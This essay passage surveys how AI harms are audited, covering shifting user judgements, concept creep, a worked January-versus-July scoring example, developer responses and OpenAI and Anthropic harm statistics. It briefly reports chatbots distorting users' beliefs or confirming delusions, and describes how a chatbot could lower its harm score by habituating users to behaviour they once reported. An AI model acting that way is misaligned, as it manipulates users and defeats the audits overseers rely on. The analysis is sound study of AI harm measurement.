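People may also report less freely if the platform judges their reports. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studied Community Notes, a system in which Twitter users add context to posts and rate one another's notes. In October 2022, Twitter started scoring users on their ratings. The share of newly annotated tweets that were about controversial topics then fell by 3.4 percentage points. Twitter also changed owners that month, so the scoring may not have caused the drop. But people who are scored have a reason to avoid subjects on which others disagree, and Cha most wants to hear about those cases.

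A more serious difficulty is that people may not notice the harm in time to mark it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A button would therefore probably catch some of the actions users regret, but very few of the false beliefs they adopt.

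An auditor can't treat the number of marks as a measure of the amount of harm. Cha acknowledges that "pluralism, disagreement, and change over time resist clean measurement", and that companies can ignore reports and other people can misuse them. Cha would prefer communities to govern these systems themselves, and sees the button as a step towards that.

### How people's judgements change

People's reactions to a system can change while the system stays the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold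 ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness stayed fairly stable.

An auditor who collects first impressions may get different results from one who waits a month, though Kirk and colleagues measured the chatbots' appeal rather than harm. They also found that remembering earlier conversations did not affect the chatbots' appeal, so the change in appeal over time does not seem to depend on personalisation.

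*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focuses on personalisation. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot remembered previous conversations, for another it had a profile of the user drawn from a questionnaire, and for the rest it had neither. People's ratings of how appropriate the answers were did not change over the five days or differ between the groups.

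This is weak evidence against Cha's picture. Five days is a short time, and Akbulut and colleagues told the chatbots not to speculate about anything users hadn't stated, so participants would not have seen anything like the uninvited list of Ethiopian stews.

Participants' views about chatbots in general did change. By the end they found it more acceptable for people to seek care or friendship from a chatbot and to tell it intimate things. Every participant had used a chatbot, so other explanations are possible, such as the effect of answering the same questions twice. If familiarity did make people more tolerant, the effect is the opposite of the one in Cha's example.

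The study also gives some support to Cha's worry about privacy. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose fastest when the chatbot remembered them, but these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an earlier three-week study in which people disclosed less to a chatbot over time, so whether disclosure rises or falls may depend on the chatbot.

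Causes are hard to identify in longer studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them different tasks and ways of talking to it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that these assignments had no significant effect in the updated results. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but they might have been worse off anyway. The 2026 paper recommends measuring a system's behaviour, people's use of it and the effects on their lives separately, because a change in one doesn't show that another has changed.

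A person's ratings can vary by chance even when their standard stays the same. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States rated how well AI-generated images represented their communities. One of them provided additional ratings as a consistency check, and the researchers found reasonably coherent judgements with some random variation. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a person's ratings vary by chance before concluding that the person's standard has shifted.

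#### Changes that the system causes

Machine-learning researchers call it "concept shift" when the right label for the same input changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that a system can cause this shift itself. For example, people who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more accurate afterwards, so a program that recommends the story may increase their interest in others like it.

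A chatbot could lower its harm score by getting users accustomed to behaviour they would once have reported. This is a particular problem for negotiated definitions, because they follow people's judgements even when the chatbot has influenced those judgements. The auditor can reduce the problem by including people who have not used the chatbot, and by asking regular users what they would think if the chatbot behaved the same way towards a friend.

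### When everyone's standard widens

Judgements can also change across a whole society. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam described how concepts of harm gradually widen. Concepts creep horizontally when people apply them to new kinds of behaviour, and vertically when they apply them to milder behaviour.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* uses bullying to illustrate both kinds of spread. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for repeated, intentional aggression by children against less powerful children. It has since spread horizontally to workplaces, online messages and deliberate exclusion, and vertically to single or unintended acts. According to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, Haslam also thinks the victim's perception has become decisive. Cha's focus on experiential harm gives users' perceptions a similar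 role in AI audits.

The evidence for concept creep is better for some concepts than others. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports that the meanings of addiction, bullying and trauma have broadened in academic psychology. Researchers have found mixed evidence that words such as "anxiety" and "grief" now appear in less emotionally intense contexts, which would indicate vertical creep.

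Researchers' interest in harm has also grown, although this does not mean that the concept itself has widened. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) searched twenty years of papers from ICWSM, a conference on social media research, for terms related to harm and unreliable information. The share of papers containing them rose from 6.2% in the earliest period to 38.1% in the latest. Early researchers may have used other words, but adding "trolling", "flaming" and "vandalism" to the search left the early figure at 6.2%. Abstracts had also become longer, which gave the terms more chances to appear. Counting only the first 100 words of each abstract reduced the latest figure to 31.0%.

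#### Progress or inflation

People disagree about whether this widening is a good thing. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two common stories. In one, often associated with the political left, societies are noticing harms they used to ignore. In the other, often associated with the right, they are becoming oversensitive and teaching people to see themselves as victims. Haslam told the New Statesman (2022) that he was shocked by the initial response to his work, which the right had taken up as evidence for its view. His position is somewhere between "conservative reaction" and "liberal celebration".

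The same concept can help people report a harm and also make that harm worse. Carmita Wood was suffering before anyone had a name for sexual harassment, and the name helped other women to complain. But *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes the hypothesis that people who learn to interpret a bad experience as a sign of mental disorder may find it more distressing. If something similar is true of microaggressions, a user who learns the word may suffer more from the same dinner list. This would not justify keeping the word from her, but it means that an auditor's questions could create some of the harm they measure.

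To find out whether a wider definition of harm is progress, an auditor has to look at what had already happened to people before the definition changed, as in Wood's case. She can't find this out by counting how many more outputs the wider definition includes.

### The same chatbot in January and July

In a fictional example, an auditor samples 1,000 of the dish chatbot's answers in January and finds that 4% are harmful. By July, the affected people have expanded the definition of harm to include guessing a user's ancestry without being asked. The auditor samples another 1,000 answers and finds that 8% are harmful, so the chatbot appears to have become twice as bad.

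Fortunately, she kept the January answers and can score both samples by both definitions.

| | January's definition | July's definition |
|---|---|---|
| January's answers | 4% | 6% |
| July's answers | 5% | 8% |

The score rose by four percentage points, but there are two ways to divide the rise between the chatbot and the definition.

| Definition used to compare the answers | Change in the chatbot | Change in the definition |
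|---|---|---|
| January's | 5 − 4 = 1 point | 8 − 5 = 3 points |
| July's | 8 − 6 = 2 points | 6 − 4 = 2 points |

Both rows add up to four points, and both are correct. They differ because the chatbot now guesses people's ancestry more often, and only July's definition counts this. Assuming July's definition also includes everything in January's, the numbers of answers are as follows.

| | January's answers | July's answers |
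|---|---|---|
| Harmful by both definitions | 40 | 50 |
| Harmful only by July's definition | 20 | 30 |

Of the 40 extra harmful answers in the July audit, 10 involve harms the auditor was already counting, and 10 are additional guesses about ancestry. The other 20 correspond to guesses the chatbot was already making in January, when nobody counted them.

The auditor should compare 4% with 5% to see whether the developer kept to the standard it accepted in January, and 6% with 8% to see whether the chatbot has become worse by the standard people hold now. She could also attribute the average of the two increases, 1.5 points, to the chatbot, but few people would have a use for that number.

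The two comparisons can even give opposite results. If the January answers had included 50 guesses about ancestry instead of 20, 9% of them would have been harmful by July's definition. The chatbot would then have become worse by January's definition, from 4% to 5%, but better by July's, from 9% to 8%. Anyone who saw only the original audits would still think that harm had doubled, from 4% to 8%.

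Random variation also affects some of these comparisons more than others. With 1,000 answers in each sample, it could easily produce a rise from 4% to 5%. The auditor would need about 6,700 answers from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The effect of the new definition is easier to measure, because she applies both definitions to the same answers.

### Scoring both ways in practice

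The example suggests a routine for repeated audits:

1. Keep the old answers, along with the questions, the version of the system and whatever it knew about the user.
2. Date each definition, and store it with examples and the verdicts people gave on them.
3. At the next audit, mix old and new answers, hide their dates and have people score them by both definitions.
4. Publish all four results.

The second step could follow the community image project, in which each organisation expressed its standard through a library of 400 annotated photographs. Later raters can learn much more from such a library than from a paragraph of instructions.

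#### Checking whether the raters have changed

The people scoring answers in July may apply January's definition differently even if the wording is the same. The auditor can check by having them score January's answers again. If they rate close to 4% of those answers harmful, as in January, they are probably applying the definition as before. If they rate 5.5% harmful, they have become stricter.

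To find out why raters have become stricter, an auditor can compare the original raters with new ones from the same population. If only the original raters have become stricter, taking part in the audit or using the chatbot may have changed them. If the new raters are just as strict, the standard may have shifted across that population.

Even a small shift in how strictly raters judge harm can affect an audit's score. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a repeated evaluation covering eight model releases, found that raters disagreed most often about whether an output was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and almost never disagreed by much. Changes in raters' strictness therefore affect an audit that counts every mild harm more than one that counts only severe harms. Auditors should report mild and severe harms separately.

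Raters' strictness can also depend on how common harmful answers are. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, explains that observers usually become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, though other research has found the opposite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, an analysis of 62 results from visual searches, found that people's criteria for reporting a target shifted more when the difference in how common targets were was larger. If the same is true of harmful answers, a developer that removes most of them could change how raters judge the rest. Mixing the old and new samples means that raters judge both under the same conditions.

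#### When the users change too

Classifying conversations with the same software keeps the definition of harm constant, but it doesn't show why the results change. Sharma and colleagues applied the same automated classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations that could disempower people rose, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from new models, users confiding more, or different people leaving ratings.

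Asking each version of a system the same questions keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison. With a personalised chatbot, the auditor also has to decide what information about a user to include. To compare the January and July versions, she can test the July version with the information stored about a user in January, which isolates the effect of the developer's update. She can also test it with everything stored by July, which adds the effects of six months of conversation. If only the second test produces more stereotypes than the January version did, the chatbot's memory is the likely cause.

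Keeping people's histories for this purpose creates a privacy risk, and if Cha is right, the users who have had to disclose the most will bear most of it. The auditor should get consent and keep only the details she needs. She can use invented histories for routine tests and occasionally check them against volunteers' real accounts.

#### Changing a limit along with its definition

A wider definition can also make an existing limit stricter without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer had agreed in January to withdraw the chatbot if more than 5.5% of its answers were harmful. Under January's definition, 4% were harmful, which was within the limit. Under July's definition, 6% of the same answers were harmful, so the chatbot would have broken the limit before it changed. The agreement should therefore specify which dated definition the limit uses. Before adopting a new definition, the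 developer and the affected people should check how the old answers score under it and decide whether to keep the 5.5% limit.

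## What developers do with the findings

Suppose the auditor tells the company behind the dish chatbot that, in 30 of its 1,000 answers in July, the chatbot guessed a user's ancestry without being asked. The company's response depends a good deal on how the auditor defined the harm.

Under a fixed definition, each guess is a defect. Engineers train the chatbot to ignore names, rerun the same questions and stop when the number of guesses is low enough. The company knows what to do and when it has finished, and an outsider can check. But nobody consults the woman who liked her Ethiopian stews before the chatbot stops suggesting them, or tells the woman who objected that anything has changed. The chatbot may also start guessing from something the test doesn't vary, such as the user's neighbourhood.

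Under a negotiated definition, the company must respond to its users' objections as well as fix the chatbot. It might let users see and delete what the chatbot has inferred about them, then ask the audit participants whether this resolves their objection. They may say no, or change their minds next year, so the work has no fixed end and is much harder to budget for than a repair.

A fixed standard can lead to redress without negotiation. The 800 people whom the benefits screener wrongly refused can claim back pay because the law already set what the office owed them. Repairing the screener doesn't get them this money, so an auditor has to ask for it separately. Negotiation is more useful for losses that have no compensation set by law, such as months of worry.

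### What followed 1,060 reported harms

*What Comes After Harm?* examines how companies, regulators and others responded to the incidents in all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the AIAAIC Repository before December 2024. The researchers picked out 671 incidents that had led to something more tangible than a public statement, such as a refund, a redesign or a consequential investigation. From 200 of these they drew up a list of ten kinds of response, grouped under four goals. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then labelled every incident. In a sample of 200, its labels matched those of human coders for 87% of the responses and 79% of the people responsible for them.

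| Goal | Share of incidents | Kinds of response |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attributing responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removing content or recalling a product (11%), penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | Design changes (11%), new laws or policies (7%), ending a product or feature (4%) |

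Statements were often the only public response, and they varied widely. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline acknowledged the problem and promised an update. Tesla answered a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

The figures for remedy and reform depend on how the researchers classified one kind of response. An earlier version of *What Comes After Harm?* reported 15% for remedy and 28% for reform, using the same incidents. Judging by the individual figures, the researchers seem to have first counted removals and recalls as reform, then moved them to remedy. Either choice is defensible, since taking down a fake nude image helps the person it shows and may also prevent further harm. But the change makes remedy look more common than reform.

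#### Three ideas of justice

The researchers assess these responses using three ideas of justice:

- In punitive justice, whoever caused the harm faces consequences in proportion to it.
- In restorative justice, whoever caused the harm acknowledges it and makes up for it, and the people harmed help to decide how.
- In transformative justice, people change the conditions that allowed the harm to happen.

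For the benefits screener, punitive justice might mean fining the office. Restorative justice would mean paying the 800 applicants, apologising and asking what else they need. Transformative justice might mean dropping the address requirement for people who don't have one.

Punishment requires a fixed definition of harm, because it is unfair to fine someone for breaking a standard that did not exist at the time. Restorative justice is closer to the view that definitions of harm should be negotiated, though people can also negotiate a remedy when harm is determined by a fixed rule.

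The record is poor by all three standards. AI companies issued statements in 46% of incidents but provided compensation in only 5%. The researchers found almost no evidence that anyone had consulted the people affected about the response. Those people appear mainly as complainants and litigants. Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents and other affected people in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. The researchers write in their discussion section that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than affected people, but their counts don't support this.

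The repository relies mostly on news coverage, so it misses private settlements and unpublicized fixes. It also misses harms that no journalist noticed, which probably get even less of a response. Nobody has worked out how many of these incidents left someone owed money, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how often people who were owed compensation received it.

### When the developer does nothing

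In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 cases in which people responded to the harms of an algorithm they didn't control. They sorted the 169 responses in these cases by three strategies, though one response can serve more than one strategy.

Some people protect themselves, as when Bangladeshi Facebook users who felt that moderators misunderstood them mixed Bengali and English letters or stopped posting publicly. These workarounds can help quickly, but only within the system's limits. For example, Booking.com users who thought its hotel scores were too generous tried entering lower ratings, but the formula could not produce a score below 2.5.

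Some people pressure whoever runs the system. Teachers' grades replaced algorithm-generated A-level grades after worldwide protests. Uber and Lyft drivers turned off their apps together to fake a shortage of drivers and push up fares. People have also sued, complained to government agencies and slashed the tyres of self-driving cars.

People also build up their ability to act later. For example, food delivery workers in China formed online groups to share ways of coping with the platforms' demands.

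DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure how well each strategy works. But their cases show that people who protect themselves can make a harm harder for auditors to see. If Bangladeshi users stop posting publicly, moderators will wrongly remove fewer of their posts, and an auditor who counts removals will record an improvement. She should also ask people what they have stopped doing.

#### Who does the work

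The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, objects that audits place most of the burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. Researchers have to find the harm, and proposals to involve affected communities would add to the burden on people already suffering from it. Companies can treat audits as a routine expense, and policymakers may neglect stronger measures such as bans on certain practices.

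One defence of audits is that developers would face less evidence of harm without them. DeVrio and colleagues note that companies often respond only when they face significant evidence and negative repercussions, and that even then their responses are often empty statements. The AI Now Institute itself accepts that independent audits such as *Gender Shades* were pivotal in spurring campaigns about AI harms.

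This is a good reason to keep auditing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who does the work. Paying participants, as Turn2us did, answers part of it. Regulators could also do more of the work. The AI Now Institute contrasts broad audits with regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago, which checked whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard. This supports a fixed definition of harm, provided the inspected company did not write it.

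### How people inside companies think about harm

Staff who receive an audit's findings have their own ideas about harm. In *Beyond Templates*, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) proposes to study these ideas through a survey and interviews with people who build or test AI products. The study would examine how personal experience, employers' norms and the media influence what practitioners count as harm. It would also examine how practitioners react to impact assessments, which are structured exercises for anticipating a system's effects. The study has no results yet.

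Its premise is that these tools are wrongly designed as if everyone who uses them meant the same thing by "harm". While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez noticed that some practitioners worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, and others about bias and overreliance on AI. Academic fields also define harm differently. AI ethics researchers tend to treat it as a measurable technical failure, often in the model itself. Researchers in human-computer interaction study it as something people experience in a particular situation, and scholars of science and technology regard it as socially constructed and political.

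If practitioners are divided in the same way, two employees could draw different conclusions from the finding about Ethiopian stews. One would look for a fault in the model, and the other would want to talk to the users. Such a division is plausible, but an impression from teaching is weak evidence for it.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) provides firmer evidence from interviews with 12 practitioners from nine companies, all of whom had involved users in testing AI products. The interviews predate today's chatbots, so they are mainly useful as history.

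The practitioners wanted users' help because their teams had blind spots and could not learn from fairness-measuring software why something offended people. Five also wanted evidence to persuade their colleagues. One said that users' bad experiences motivated business owners "way better than numbers".

Yet all 12 said they needed clear numbers to get leadership to act. When one practitioner had only "a complex story" about users' objections, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". But relying on numbers had its own problem, because a majority vote could hide the complaints the team needed to hear. One practitioner pointed out that a tester who disagrees with everyone else may be the one who has found a problem.

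Eight practitioners expected companies to prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One said the business team would have to put a large group from a major research institute ahead of a single user from a community college. Six mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and one thought a report by users would be "extremely useful if it only goes to us".

The interviewees had chosen to involve users, and three did so on their own initiative, outside their official roles. Companies where nobody tries to involve users are probably less receptive. The interviews therefore suggest that even a carefully negotiated account of harm may be reduced to a percentage before it reaches the people in charge, or may not reach them at all.

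### Harm categories that developers write themselves

Developers also look for harm without waiting for an auditor. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company gave three estimates for ChatGPT's users in a given week:

- About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
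- About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thinking in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counts it separately. With 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time, the three estimates would come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people would be in more than one group.

OpenAI drew up the categories and had outside mental health experts review them. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI does not say that people who have had psychosis or been suicidal helped define the categories.

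OpenAI then turned the categories into tests, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. On the mental health test, an automated grader scored the new version of GPT-5 as 92% compliant with OpenAI's standard, against 27% for the previous version, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o, found 39% fewer undesirable answers, and OpenAI estimated that such answers fell by 65% in real use. These figures involve different conversations and sometimes different models, so they needn't match, but a reader who saw only the automated test would see the largest improvement. All of these models are now more than a year old.

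#### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to study whether Claude distorts people's judgement. They count someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

This definition is fixed, but much of the standard comes from the user. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves, so they reject training an AI to have predetermined "good" values. Two users could therefore send the same Claude-drafted message, and only the one who did not mean it would be disempowered.

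Users' values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers measured only the potential for disempowerment, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For example, confirming a delusion counts as severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs. Users supplied the conversations, but the researchers wrote the categories and another copy of Claude applied them.

More than 95% of that copy's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would fail only on severe cases.

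#### Why the figures can't be compared

Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations. This looks almost identical to OpenAI's 0.07%, but the resemblance is a coincidence.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs |
| Who wrote the categories | The company, with review by outside experts | Researchers at the company and elsewhere |
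| Does a careful answer remove the case? | No | Usually |

A user with mania who gets a careful answer still counts in OpenAI's figure, but the conversation would probably not count in Anthropic's. The units also differ, since OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose each Claude user had 20 conversations a week. The severe conversations would involve 0.076% of users if those users had only severe conversations, or 1.5% if no user had more than one severe conversation.

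Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of mania, and a detector finds 630 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,630 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. A small change in the detector or the definition could therefore change the total a lot, even if users stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

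### Whether users' own verdicts are enough

Developers can miss harm if they define it as whatever users object to and measure it by user ratings. People in Anthropic's study tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favorably, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of such beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs that users had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. Waiting for people to change their minds would therefore miss the larger group. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

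Developers can also make the harm worse by training chatbots on ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers to guide a chatbot's training. Its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

Developers have reasons not to dismiss the users. Anthropic points out that people who leave ratings may not be typical. The classifier could also be wrong about which beliefs are questionable, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may want to defer to an AI. Someone who asks an AI to write a difficult message may be happy with the result.

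The results show that a thumbs-up is poor evidence that no harm occurred. They count less against negotiation, because people who negotiate can hear new facts and take time to reconsider. How far to trust a user's judgement also depends on the kind of harm. The woman who finds the stew list insulting can report the insult, but a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him can't report a false belief, because he thinks it is true.

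### How a developer can capture a definition

A developer captures a definition of harm when it gains enough control over the definition to make it serve the developer's own interests. This can happen whether the definition is fixed or negotiated.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid bad findings under a fixed definition is to choose a narrow one. The AI Now Institute makes this criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks" to fundamental rights. The phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything, so the company or its auditor can concentrate on the least threatening issues. The consultancy Deloitte has already proposed using its own methods where the law specifies none. A developer can also train a system on questions very similar to those in the test, or revise a category after a bad result and compare the new figure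 with the old one.

A developer who negotiates the definition of harm can choose whom to negotiate with. A practitioner interviewed by Deng, Shen and colleagues said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from users outside the product's target audience, and worried that this could amount to "ethics-washing". A developer can also keep complaints private, or treat attendance at a workshop as approval of the product. The AI Now Institute similarly warns that people will mistake participation for democratic control.

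Captured negotiations seem harder to expose than narrow definitions. Anyone can read a narrow definition and point out what it omits, as critics did when the Pymetrics audit left out Black women. To check a company's claim that it consulted the community and the community was satisfied, an outsider would have to find out who attended, what they were told and whether anyone objected. But a narrow definition can do more damage if it becomes law, because it then applies to every company until legislators change it.

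The auditor of the benefits screener can make both kinds of capture harder by agreeing some conditions with the office before the audit starts:

- A claimants' organisation, not the office, chooses which claimants take part.
- The auditor keeps some test applications secret, so that nobody can adjust the screener to fit them.
- The office publishes the definition, the results and any objections from participants.
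- It answers each finding in writing by a set date, and treats back pay for past applicants separately from repairs to the system.

The office could still reject a finding, but it would have to give its reasons in public, and claimants could challenge those reasons in court or take them to a journalist.
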